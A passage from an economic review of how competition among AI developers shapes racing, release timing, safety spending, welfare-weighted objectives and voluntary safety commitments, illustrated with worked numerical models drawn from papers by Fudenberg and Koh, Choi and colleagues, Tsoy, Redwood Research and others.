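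The two economists remark that concern for social losses would shrink the range of conditions in which both firms always race. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because it lets paced firms grow faster. Patience has the same effect, because the hazard in a race tends to grow over time and a patient firm gives more weight to later years.

The threat of a future race can also sustain pacing if each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race permanently once either stops. Under a broader set of profit functions, and if the hazard's upper bound is low enough, this threat works if and only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing at every stage. The threat has the form of a competitor-contingent commitment, which had no use in models that treat the rival's conduct as fixed.

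Such a threat requires each firm to notice when the other breaks the pattern. In a variant of the model, a new system earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it builds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the example's other numbers, cheating is worth 0.345 to a firm in the model if its rival finds out at once and 0.417 if its rival never does. Pacing is worth 0.40, so cheating is worth more once the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of time.

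At higher risk, where h is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Below the lower cutoff, they cannot sustain it at all. Between these cutoffs, firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag. A profit-maximising company could therefore have a reason to accept the kind of oversight Amodei proposes.

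### Too early or too late, too little or too much

Competition can make companies launch too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release a system now or test it for one period first. If a released system proves unsafe, the firm pays a liability and withdraws it. A release shows for certain whether the system is safe, whereas a test may miss a fault. If a firm releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

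Suppose, for illustration, that tests are perfect, each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the liability is ten times the profit a safe system earns in one period. An early release then loses 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, and the firms would together do best to test first. But a firm that releases alone also gains market share if both systems turn out safe. With a moderate correlation between the two systems' risks (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), that happens 85.5% of the time. The outcome depends on the share that the first firm keeps:

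- If it keeps 70% of the market, going first gains 0.855 × 0.2 = 0.171, which exceeds the loss. Both firms release early, whatever each expects of the other.
- If it keeps 60%, the gain is 0.086. That is less than the 0.1 that a firm loses by releasing alone, but more than the 0.05 it loses when both release and share the market. Each firm releases early only if it expects the other to do so.
- If it keeps 55%, the gain is 0.043, and both firms test first.

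Greater similarity between the two systems makes the race more likely here, because it raises the chance that both are safe and will compete for the same customers.

Similarity has the opposite effect when tests are poor. If the systems are identical, one firm's release tells the other everything it needs to know, so each would rather let its rival take the risk. Suppose the chance of a fault is 14%, tests catch 72% of faults, the first firm keeps 55% of the market, and the liability is still ten times one period's profit. The model then gives a firm these payoffs:

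| | Rival releases early | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Firm tests first | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Each firm does better by testing first, whatever the other does, so both test, and their combined profit is 0.19. It would have been 0.32 if at least one of them had released early. Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry. In their main set of cases, the firms release too early when the chance of a fault is low and too late when it is higher. When it is higher still, they would wait even if they acted together.

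These comparisons again use joint profit as the benchmark. When the harm to society is large and the second period is not weighted too heavily, welfare is highest if neither firm releases early, so a delay that costs the firms money may be good for the public. Even a monopolist's timing matches the planner's only if its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm to society and C is what consumers gain from a safe system for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is half the harm. A higher liability makes the firm wait too long, and a lower one makes it release too soon.

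Competition can also either raise or lower spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency that reduces such accidents lowers its costs and takes business from the other agencies. Business stealing therefore rewards a firm for being safer in this model, whereas it makes the labs in Gan's model rush.

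The agencies therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. With m firms whose products are substitutes to a degree γ between 0 and 1, the return on safety to one firm exceeds the return to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

For five firms and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. The same firms' incentive is about 7% too weak when measured against market welfare, which also includes the value customers get from the products. Whether the firms spend too much therefore depends on the benchmark, and even market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it lowers the profits that safer products would protect.

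The supplier of the model is in a different position, one closer to that of a frontier developer. Its safety training benefits every agency, but the supplier bargains with each separately over fees and captures only part of the benefit. It may therefore spend less on safety training than the industry as a whole would want, even though the agencies would together be willing to pay for more.

Tsoy restricts his results to lesser errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers notice these lesser errors and can punish a business for them. They are much less able to see that a developer has lowered the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so a competitive incentive to avoid bad advice gives little reason to expect a similar incentive to avoid catastrophe.

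### Assumed motives

These papers all assume that AI companies act for private gain, and none of them shows it. Gan's calibration also makes it hard to use a lab's speed as evidence of its motives. He can refit κ to a research share of 25% (κ = 0.061) or 75% (κ = 0.082) instead of 50%. An analyst who chooses κ after seeing how fast the labs go can therefore explain many different speeds. Welfare models have the same problem.

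A defender of these models can argue that assuming firms care only about profit is useful, even if it is too harsh. If such firms can restrain themselves when risk is high, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that also care about the public should find it easier. The assumption is weaker support for predicting reckless racing, because real companies may care about others in a way the model leaves out.

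A company may also want to lead for reasons other than money, such as a belief that it would handle powerful AI more responsibly than its rivals. Its payoff would still rise with its chance of winning, and in Gan's formula this belief has the same effect as a larger commercial prize. If the company is right, its lead benefits everyone, and it would be a mistake to call it business stealing. But if three labs each believe they are the most responsible, at most one can be right, and they may race as hard as three labs that want only revenue.

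Outsiders can check some parts of the assumed payoff. Choi and colleagues support their assumption of a first-mover advantage with three mechanisms: usage data improves a model, a better internal model speeds up the next round of research, and customers find it costly to switch. They also cite work suggesting that the advantage from data is weaker when rivals can obtain the same data or when further data adds little. If the first-mover advantage were small, their model would predict fewer premature releases, even from companies that care only about profit.

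A developer's reaction to its rivals is limited evidence of its motives, because a company that maximised social welfare would also react to a rival's speed, which changes the risk for everyone. But such a company would not speed up merely because the winner stood to take more revenue from the losers, since that transfer would leave total welfare unchanged. To tell whether a developer is maximising welfare or its own profit, an analyst would need cases in which the winner's private gain changed while the risk and the public benefit stayed much the same.

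## Developers that care partly about welfare, and when one objective is enough

A developer may also care about both profit and welfare, in which case it maximises

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × welfare.

Here λ is the welfare weight, which is 0 for a pure profit-seeker and 1 for a developer that shares the planner's aims. Welfare already includes the developer's own payoff, so the objective can also be written as

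own payoff + λ × everyone else's payoff.

A developer with a weight of 0.2 will therefore give up at most 0.2 units of its own payoff to gain one unit for others.

### Reasons for spending on safety

Whether one weight can describe a company depends on why the company spends anything on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers several reasons. In its model, a developer can make an AI deployment safer or more useful, and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, called the safety budget. People who want more safety can try to raise this budget, or they can improve safety techniques so that the same loss of usefulness gives more protection.

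The "rushed reasonable developer" has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety, but circumstances force it to keep building. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and think that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Under one of Redwood Research's definitions, safety is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness is the chance that other people cause none. Both are part of public welfare, so this developer has a welfare weight of 1 even while it deploys a risky model.

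Redwood Research reaches the surprising conclusion that making such a developer more capable leads it to spend more on safety. If each further gain in speed is worth less than the last, a faster developer loses less by slowing down. The effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks in question, but people who do care have some influence over it. Employees might threaten to quit, for example. In the most efficient bargain, the company accepts changes up to a fixed total cost and lets those employees choose the changes. Suppose it will spend 3 units, and three measures are available:

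| Measure | Cost to the company | Harm to others prevented | Approval from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The employees choose A and B, which together prevent 22 units of harm. A company with a welfare weight of 0.2 would make the same choice without any pressure, because it adopts a measure whenever 0.2 times the harm prevented exceeds the cost. If research halved every cost, the company with a fixed budget would adopt all three measures and still spend 3. The company with a fixed weight would still reject C, which would cost 1.5 for a benefit it values at 1.2, and would spend only 1.5 on A and B.

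Now suppose the company adopts C to satisfy outsiders, spending the same 3 units to prevent only 6 units of harm. No welfare weight can explain both adopting C, which requires a weight of at least 0.5, and rejecting A, which requires one below 0.1.

Redwood Research gives three examples of pressure that works this way. Employees may criticise the company without having thought much about which measures matter. Outside risk assessors may concentrate on what they can justify to an important audience. Legislators have to name countermeasures in advance and choose ones that someone can verify, while companies lobby to change the text. In each case the company is trying to satisfy the people applying the pressure, so the resulting protection depends on what those people ask for and can check.

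A law that capped the total risk a company may impose would avoid this problem, since the company would look for the cheapest way to stay below the cap. Redwood Research doubts that such a law would work as intended. It expects developers to impose a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and argues that governments that agreed with this estimate would take far more drastic action. If a company was assessed as below a regulator's threshold, Redwood Research would therefore distrust the assessment.

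The post gives no data on how common each situation is. It predicts both efficient and distorted bargains, with the distorted ones plausibly more important. A welfare weight inferred from a company's past measures may therefore fail to predict its next measure, because a new regulator or a change in public opinion can alter the company's choices without changing its values.

### Two developers choosing a speed

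The rest of this section assumes that a developer's weight is stable and asks what happens when it meets a rival. A small example with invented numbers is enough to show the main effects. Two developers each choose a speed of development, x₁ and x₂, and their total speed is X = x₁ + x₂. Developer i, whose rival is j, has the payoff

Uᵢ = 2xᵢ + (xᵢ − xⱼ) − ½xᵢ² − ⅛X².

- 2xᵢ is the revenue from the developer's own progress.
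- (xᵢ − xⱼ) is the reward for being ahead. The rival loses exactly the same amount, so this term is business stealing.
- ½xᵢ² is the cost of speed in chips and staff, and each further increase in speed costs more than the last.
- ⅛X² is the developer's own share of the expected harm. Total harm is ½X², and it rises faster than speed because safety research has less time to keep up. Each developer bears a quarter of it and the public bears the remaining half.

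Social welfare is

W = 3X − ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½X².

Each unit of speed brings 2 in revenue and 1 in benefits to customers and the rest of the public, which gives 3X. The other terms are the two developers' costs and all of the harm. The rewards for being ahead cancel out.

If one developer goes slightly faster, welfare changes at the rate 3 − xᵢ − X. The planner sets this rate to zero for both developers, so each goes at speed 1 and welfare is 3. A profit-seeking developer instead sets 3 − xᵢ − ¼X to zero, because it counts only a quarter of the harm. If both developers do this, each chooses speed 2 and welfare is 0. Each developer's own payoff is also 0, compared with 1 at the planner's speeds.

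If both developers have the same welfare weight λ, each chooses

x = 2/(1 + λ),

and welfare is 12λ/(1 + λ)². A weight of only 0.1 brings welfare to 0.99, about a third of what the planner achieves, and a weight of 0.5 brings it to 2.67. Small amounts of concern have a large effect here because racing developers are so far above the best speed that the first reductions prevent a lot of harm for little lost benefit.

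The same example helps answer a question from GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool for exploring risky competition in AI, about whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. Suppose a breakthrough halves the harm at every speed. Profit-seeking developers respond by going faster, at 2.4 instead of 2, so harm falls from 8 to 5.76 rather than to 4. The planner also goes faster, at 1.5 instead of 1, and harm rises from 2 to 2.25. Welfare still rises, from 3 to 4.5, because the extra progress is worth more than the extra harm. An increase in risk after a safety breakthrough therefore doesn't show that developers are indifferent to the public.

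### One public-spirited developer

When both developers maximise W, they reach the planner's speeds without anyone in charge. The result is different when only one of them does. Here are the outcomes when developer 2 seeks profit and developer 1 follows various rules:

| Developer 1's rule | Speed of developer 1 | Speed of developer 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 2 | 2 | 0 |
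| Maximise welfare | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Copy the planner's speed | 1 | 2.2 | 1.56 |
| Maximise welfare, plus 2 per unit of its own lead | 1.44 | 2.11 | 1.07 |

If developer 1 maximises welfare, it chooses a third of the planner's speed. The planner would slow both developers, but developer 1 can slow only itself, and its rival's speed makes each further unit of progress more dangerous. The rival also speeds up because the total risk is lower, offsetting a fifth of developer 1's reduction.

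If developer 1 copies the planner's speed of 1, welfare is 1.56 instead of 1.67. Developer 1 therefore chooses a different speed from the planner, even though it shares the planner's values.

The welfare-maximising choice also lowers developer 1's own payoff from 0 to −2.28, mostly because it is so far behind, while its rival's payoff rises to 3.06. A company with outside investors might be unable to keep this up for long, even if its directors wanted to. With a second profit-seeking rival on the same terms, developer 1 would stop altogether, because the two rivals would each choose a speed of 2 and any progress by developer 1 would then do more harm than good.

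The last row of the table describes a developer much like Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer". This developer believes the world is better off when it leads, and it values each unit of its lead at 2. It chooses a speed of 1.44, more than four times the speed it would choose without that belief. If the belief is mistaken, welfare falls from 1.67 to 1.07.

A planner with the same belief would stop developer 2 and run developer 1 at 2.5. Developer 1 cannot stop its rival, so even with this more favourable view of its own lead, the planner's solution is not a good prediction of what developer 1 would do.

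If both developers hold this belief about themselves, each chooses a speed of 1.67 and neither gets the lead it wanted. Two developers with a welfare weight of 0.2 and no such belief would choose the same speed, so an observer could not tell from the developers' conduct alone whether they cared little about the public or cared a great deal and distrusted each other.

### When a welfare-maximising firm lowers welfare

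Economists were studying markets where firms have different objectives long before AI companies existed. A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few large firms, at least one of which has a different objective from the rest. Usually a state-owned firm maximises welfare and private firms maximise profit.

De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, found that welfare can be higher when a state-owned firm maximises profit than when it maximises welfare. This happens when there are enough private firms and all firms move at the same time. They also considered a welfare-maximising firm that moves first and a fully nationalised industry. In an earlier working paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*, De Fraja and Delbono (1986) called the result for profit maximisation "rather paradoxical".

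Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, sets out the model behind it. All firms make the same product, whose price falls as total output rises. Each firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises with its own output. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output and a firm's marginal cost equals its output. Leaving out fixed costs, which are the same either way, welfare is then:

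| Number of private rivals | State-owned firm maximises welfare | State-owned firm maximises profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.00 | 31.25 |
| 2 | 36.11 | 36.00 |
| 3 | 38.78 | 38.89 |
| 10 | 45.41 | 45.56 |

With three private rivals, the welfare-maximising firm makes 2.86 units and each rival makes 1.43. If that firm maximises profit instead, all four firms make 1.67. Maximising welfare therefore raises total output from 6.67 to 7.14, which benefits customers. But the firm's last unit costs twice as much to make as a rival's last unit, so the industry could make the same output for less. Claude and Hindriks (2004), in *Strategic Privatization and Regulation Policy in Mixed Markets*, attribute the paradox to these two effects. When there are many private firms, competition already keeps output high, so the extra production cost can outweigh the gain from higher output.

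The losses in the table are less than half a percent, and the paradox depends on its assumptions. If every firm has the same constant marginal cost, the waste disappears. Claude and Hindriks show that a single welfare-maximising firm then achieves the best possible outcome. The case for seeking profit also fails if the state-owned firm can set its output first.

The two-developer example contains the same kind of waste. When one developer maximises welfare and the other seeks profit, their total speed is 2.67 and welfare is 1.67. When both have a welfare weight of 0.5, total speed is the same but welfare is 2.67. Welfare differs only because one developer going very fast spends more than two going at a moderate pace. An analyst who knew only the industry's average welfare weight would therefore predict total speed correctly, but not welfare.

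In this example the public-spirited developer still does much more good than harm, raising welfare from 0 to 1.67. The reversal in De Fraja and Delbono's model also relies on private competition correcting the original problem, that firms produce too little. In a race, developers go too fast, and more competitors tend to make that worse. The model's result therefore gives little support for telling a safety-minded AI company to behave like its rivals, though it is a good reason to check what the company's concern for welfare achieves once its rivals have responded.

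Partial concern for welfare may be better for society than full concern or none. In *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, Matsumura (1998) studied a private firm competing with one owned jointly by the state and private investors, which weighs both profit and welfare. Matsumura found that neither full state ownership nor full private ownership of that firm is best for society.

Claude and Hindriks calculate the best welfare weight when the mixed firm has higher costs than its private rival. Suppose nobody will pay more than 10 for the product and the private firm makes each unit at a cost of 1. If the mixed firm's unit cost is 1.5, the best weight is 0.93. It falls to 0.8 at a cost of 2 and to zero at 2.8.

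The AI example gives a similar answer even though both developers have the same costs. Against a profit-seeking rival, welfare is highest when developer 1 has a weight of 0.8. It then chooses a speed of 0.57, and welfare is 1.71 instead of 1.67. A developer with full concern for welfare takes its rival's speed as given, so it overlooks that going slightly faster would make the rival slow down. The lower weight happens to correct for this. A developer with full concern could achieve the same result by committing to a speed of 0.57 before its rival chose.

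*Delegation in a mixed oligopoly* (2009) found that, with more rivals, giving a state-owned firm's manager a contract that rewards both profit and welfare can raise or lower welfare, depending on the number of private firms and their costs.

Poyago-Theotoky points out that selling part of a state-owned firm leads to the same mixed objective as giving its manager such a contract. Similarly, an AI company whose board appoints a commercially minded chief executive could act on a lower welfare weight than the board holds, and the board might have wanted that for the public's sake. The weight inferred from a company's conduct may therefore differ from that of the people who control it.

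### What competing developers jointly maximise

Competition between developers may have the same result as maximising a single objective, even if no developer maximises welfare. A monopolist maximises its profit, and a perfectly competitive industry behaves as if one agent were maximising social welfare, although each firm pursues only its own profit. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) derives the conditions under which a few strategic firms also behave as if they were maximising a single "fictitious" objective.

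Game theorists call such an objective a potential function, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996. Its slope in each player's choice equals the slope of that player's own payoff, so a developer that gains by changing its speed raises the potential by the same amount. At the potential's highest point, no developer can gain by changing only its own speed, so that point is an equilibrium.

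In the two-developer example, each profit-seeker's payoff has the slope 3 − xᵢ − ¼X. The function with these slopes is

P = 3X − ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ⅛X².

The potential differs from W only in the last term, which is ⅛X² instead of ½X². The two competitors therefore choose the same speeds as a planner who counts only a quarter of the harm. If both developers have a welfare weight of λ, the potential includes a fraction (1 + 3λ)/4 of the harm. This fraction rises from a quarter when they care only about themselves (λ = 0) to one when they care fully about welfare (λ = 1).

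One objective is enough to predict the two speeds here, so the analyst can solve a single maximisation problem instead of a game. But a higher P does not mean a better outcome. From the planner's speeds to the competitive ones, P rises from 4.5 to 6 while W falls from 3 to 0.

The resemblance between P and W is also partly a coincidence. The 3 in W is revenue of 2 plus a public benefit of 1, while the 3 in P is revenue of 2 plus a reward of 1 for being ahead. That reward is pure business stealing and doesn't benefit the public. If the reward and the public benefit were not equal, P would differ from W in more than the weight it gives to harm.

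Many games have no potential function. When payoffs are smooth and each developer chooses one number, such as a speed, the condition is

∂²U₁/∂x₁∂x₂ = ∂²U₂/∂x₁∂x₂.

In words, a small increase in developer 2's speed must change developer 1's incentive to speed up by the same amount as a small increase in developer 1's speed changes developer 2's incentive. With more than two developers, the condition must hold for every pair. In the example, both sides equal −¼ because each developer bears the same share of the harm.

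If one developer maximises welfare and the other seeks profit, the two sides are −1 and −¼, and the condition fails. An analyst can make it hold by multiplying the profit-seeker's payoff by 4, which does not affect its choices. The resulting function is W, except that it counts the profit-seeker's costs and the benefits of the profit-seeker's speed four times. Maximising this function gives the correct speeds, 0.33 and 2.33, but it would be odd to call it anyone's view of the public good.

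Rescaling the payoffs does not always work. Suppose developer 1 speeds up whenever its rival does, because it fears falling behind, while developer 2 slows down when its rival speeds up, because the total risk has grown. The two sides of the condition then have opposite signs, so multiplying a payoff by a positive number cannot make them equal.

A potential function may also have several peaks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing can both be equilibria at the same level of risk, and a function with a single peak could not represent both. Slade shows that an equilibrium that is not a maximum of the fictitious objective is generally unstable, which gives an analyst a reason to ignore it, but her result does not help the analyst choose between two peaks.

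The most serious error is to treat a potential function as a description of what developers value. Suppose an analyst sees both developers at a speed of 2 and concludes that they are maximising welfare but underestimate the harm by three-quarters. This explanation fits the observed speeds exactly. But if investors become keener to back whoever is ahead, and the reward for a lead doubles from 1 to 2 per unit, profit-seeking developers would speed up to 2.67 and welfare would fall to −5.33. The analyst would predict no change, because the reward does not appear in W.

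The size of the response can therefore help distinguish the developers' motives. If both developers have a weight of λ, doubling the reward raises each one's speed by 2(1 − λ)/(3(1 + λ)). The increase is 0.67 for profit-seekers, 0.22 for developers with a weight of 0.5, and zero for welfare-maximisers.

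## Why a developer would bind itself at all

A safety commitment takes options away. A company that promises to pause when a model passes a danger threshold gives up the chance to carry on, yet it could always have paused without promising anything. If the company is the only decision-maker and its aims never change, the promise cannot help it. Let A be the set of actions open to it later, B the smaller set that the promise would leave, and V(a, s) the value of action a when the facts turn out to be s. The proof takes two lines:

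max V(a, s) over B ≤ max V(a, s) over A for every s, because every action in B is also in A;

therefore E[max V(a, s) over B] ≤ E[max V(a, s) over A].

Suppose a pause gains 2 if the danger is real and loses 3 if the alarm is false, and the two cases are equally likely. A developer that waits to learn whether the danger is real pauses only when it is, and expects to gain 1. A developer that has promised to pause in either case expects to lose 0.5.

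The proof holds whatever V measures. In a simple model, the company therefore has no reason to publish a safety framework, whether it maximises social welfare or only its own interests. Monetary economists faced the same problem. As Fischer wrote in 1988, the case for tying a central bank to a rule looked weak until 1977, because a bank with discretion could always adopt any policy a rule would prescribe.

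The argument assumes that whoever makes the promise and whoever later acts on it want the same thing, and that nobody else behaves differently because of the promise. A developer has a motive to commit only if at least one of these assumptions is false.

### Directors who expect to be tempted

Today's directors may not trust their successors, or themselves in two years' time. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem in household saving. A person will later divide a fixed sum between spending c and saving k. Beforehand, they want to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures how urgent spending turns out to be. When the time comes, they maximise θU(c) + βW(k), so if β is below 1, they give saving less weight than they had planned. Only the person can observe θ, so no outsider could enforce a contract that depended on it.

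Complete freedom is best when there is no temptation (β = 1), as in the two-line proof. If there is temptation, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and under a condition on how θ is distributed, no other restriction is needed.

A board's problem with its managers has the same form. Suppose the managers will divide computing power between capability research and safety research, each with logarithmic returns, and will give safety half the weight that the board gives it. Before dividing it they learn whether capability research is worth 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times as much as safety research, and the three values are equally likely. The safety shares are then:

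| Relative value of capability research | Board's preferred share | Managers' free choice | Managers' choice with a 44% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 25% | 44% |

Judged by its own objective, the board does better by fixing the share at 50% than by leaving the managers free, and better still by setting a 44% minimum. When capability research is worth least, the managers choose 50% without being required to, so the board can set the minimum to suit the other two cases.

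A welfare-maximising model can represent this motive if the analyst treats the board as the decision-maker and the managers' later conduct as a constraint. But no single welfare function explains both the promise and the later wish to escape it. A rule that restrains managers also doesn't show that the board is public-spirited, since owners who want only profit face employees whose interests differ from theirs too. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Boukouras, 2015) models a worker who enjoys private benefits for as long as a project employs her, and so has a reason to let it run late. The entrepreneur can sometimes raise the firm's value by hiring a manager on a short-term contract.

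### People who plan around the promise

Commitment can help even when nobody's preferences change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, assume a government with a fixed social objective that everyone accepts. Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the best policy is to build dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Stokey (2003), in *“Rules vs. Discretion” After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result is surprising because it arises even in a society of identical households.

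In a simplified form of their argument, let a be the later policy and x what people do beforehand, which depends on the policy they expect. A policymaker who decides at the last moment sets

∂W/∂a = 0,

while one who can bind itself in advance sets

∂W/∂a + (∂W/∂x) × x′(a) = 0.

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do before the policymaker acts. A policymaker that decides only after people have acted takes their actions as fixed and so leaves this effect out, even if it weighs the future carefully.

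A developer that maximises welfare could do better by binding itself in advance, because its customers prepare for what they expect it to do. Suppose hospitals rely on a model that proves faulty. If they have no backups, withdrawing the model does 10 units of harm and leaving it running does 6, so the developer leaves it running. Hospitals that expect this have no reason to pay for backups, and society loses 6. If the developer had bound itself to withdraw faulty models, the hospitals would have bought backups for 1 unit, and withdrawal would have done only 2 units of harm, for a total loss of 3.

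In this example, the developer's objective is the welfare function itself, and it still gains from making a promise. An analyst can therefore keep the welfare objective but has to drop the assumption of a social planner who controls everyone's actions, since that planner would simply order the hospitals to keep backups.

### Moving a rival

Rivals may also respond to a promise. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

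The bet fails if the seller doesn't know of it or can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it. It also fails if the seller has meanwhile made a similar bet never to go below $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Schelling adds that a buyer can get the same effect by sending an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time, or by staking a public reputation on the price.

Economists later applied the idea of the agent to companies. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) considers a monopolist facing a possible entrant. Once the entrant has arrived, fighting it costs more than sharing the market. A manager known to enjoy fighting entrants may earn the owner more than one who maximises profit, because the entrant stays away.

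In Fershtman and Judd (1987), *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, two owners each choose how much to reward a manager for sales as well as profit. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output and each unit costs 4 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 2 units and earns 4. If only one owner rewards sales, that owner's firm makes 3 units, the rival cuts its output to 1.5, and the first firm's profit rises to 4.5. If both owners reward sales, each firm makes 2.4 units and earns 2.88. When firms compete by setting prices instead, owners reward their managers for selling less. Under either kind of competition, the managers have to know each other's contracts, and the owners can change them only rarely.

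The direction matters just as much for AI developers. In the two-developer example, a welfare-maximiser raises welfare from 1.67 to 1.71 by committing to a speed of 0.57, instead of 0.33, before its profit-seeking rival chooses. The whole gain comes from the rival slowing from 2.33 to 2.29. If the rival had stayed at 2.33, welfare would have fallen to 1.61.

That promise is also hard to keep. Once the rival has settled on 2.29, the welfare-maximiser would do best to drop back to 0.36, which would raise welfare to 1.76. A rival that expected this would not slow down. The developer therefore gains from the promise only if it cannot take it back, even though its objective never changes, as in the flood plain example.

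Even this public-spirited promise commits the developer to going faster than it otherwise would. A profit-seeker with the same power to commit first would go faster still, choosing a speed of 2.34 instead of 2. Its rival would slow to 1.93, its own payoff would rise from 0 to 0.07, and welfare would fall from 0 to −0.93. An unconditional promise of restraint helps a selfish developer only if the rival slows down in return, as it might if each developer speeds up mainly for fear of being left behind. A wish to influence rivals is therefore a poor explanation of a unilateral safety promise unless there is evidence of how those rivals respond.

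### Keeping a promise while the other side keeps its own

A conditional promise can work where an unconditional one fails. Suppose the two profit-seekers choose their speeds again in every period, and each undertakes to go at speed 1 for as long as the other does. If either breaks the pact, both return to racing for good. Each earns 1 in every period while the pact lasts. A developer that breaks it does best at a speed of 2.2, which earns 1.9 once, and both earn 0 from then on. Let d be the value of next period's payoff relative to this period's. Keeping the pact is worthwhile if

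1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) ≥ 1.9,

which requires d to be about 0.47 or more.

The developer that kept its word loses 0.98 in the period of the breach, so each has good reason to watch the other. If a breach took two periods to detect, the cheat would earn 1.9 twice, and d would have to be at least 0.69. The pact is also harder to sustain if the race may end soon. If there is a 30% chance that one side will have won by next period, a developer that values that period at 0.6 has an effective d of only 0.42, which is too low for the pact to hold. A similar threat sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

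Concern for the public makes the pact only slightly easier to sustain. If both developers have a welfare weight of 0.5, the minimum d falls from 0.47 to 0.44. They gain less by breaking the pact, but the race that follows a breach is also milder, so the threat of it deters them less.

This motive arises in models of competing developers. If two developers both maximised social welfare, each would choose speed 1 without a pact, and making commitments conditional on the other's conduct would add nothing. A company that makes its promise depend on its rivals' conduct must therefore doubt either that they share its objective or that they share its view of the risk.

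### Staff, customers and governments

Outsiders who cannot see how careful a developer is may learn something from what it is willing to promise. Suppose a developer gains 2 from being thought careful, through better recruits, more trusting customers and easier relations with governments. A careful developer would lose 1 by promising to pause, because its safeguards are usually ready in time, while a careless one would lose 4, because it would have to stop more often. Only the careful developer makes the promise, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

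A public-spirited company could want to be trusted for the sake of its mission, so wanting trust is compatible with maximising welfare. But the model must also include careless developers, because if everyone knew that all developers maximised the same welfare function, none of them would have anything to signal.

A company may also promise restraint to avoid a law. Innes and Sam (2008), who study voluntary cuts in pollution, credit Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) with the idea that such cuts can deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards. Innes and Sam also list other possible motives, such as avoiding future liability, heading off boycotts and reducing the number of official inspections. They add that a firm that already meets a high standard may want the government to impose it on everyone, because that raises its rivals' costs.

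An AI company can forestall a safety law by voluntarily providing part of its protection. Suppose the law would cost the company 10 and be worth 5 to campaigners, who would have to spend 3 to get it passed. If the company provides 40% of the protection, the campaigners have only 3 left to gain, which is no more than they would spend, so they don't campaign. This costs the company 4 instead of 10. The campaigners end up with 2 either way, but everyone who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign loses 60% of the protection.

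A developer that maximised welfare might also prefer a promise to a law, for example if the law were clumsy, but it would not stop at the minimum protection needed to keep campaigners from pushing for legislation. Promising just enough to forestall a law therefore fits a company that pursues its own payoff. If that is the motive, promises should grow when legislation looks likely and shrink when the threat recedes.

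However, this motive depends on a real threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to firms that reach environmental goals. Earlier papers treated these agreements as a cheap way for firms to pre-empt regulation. Lyon's more general model suggests that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. In that case, a firm's voluntary promise does not pre-empt the tax, because the tax would not have passed anyway.

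### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

All these motives are stronger if someone can punish a developer that breaks its word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares punishing only those who break a promise with punishing everyone who takes risks. In its model, two teams race through a fixed number of steps towards a prize. In each round a team works either safely, which has a cost and moves it one step, or unsafely, which has no cost and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability q.

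The prize is much larger than anything the teams earn along the way, so the other terms hardly matter. If we set the return per round to each of two safe teams at 1, two unsafe teams get (1 − q)s each, because they share the prize sooner but may lose it. An unsafe team facing a safe one doesn't have to share the prize, so it gets 2(1 − q)s, while the safe team gets almost nothing.

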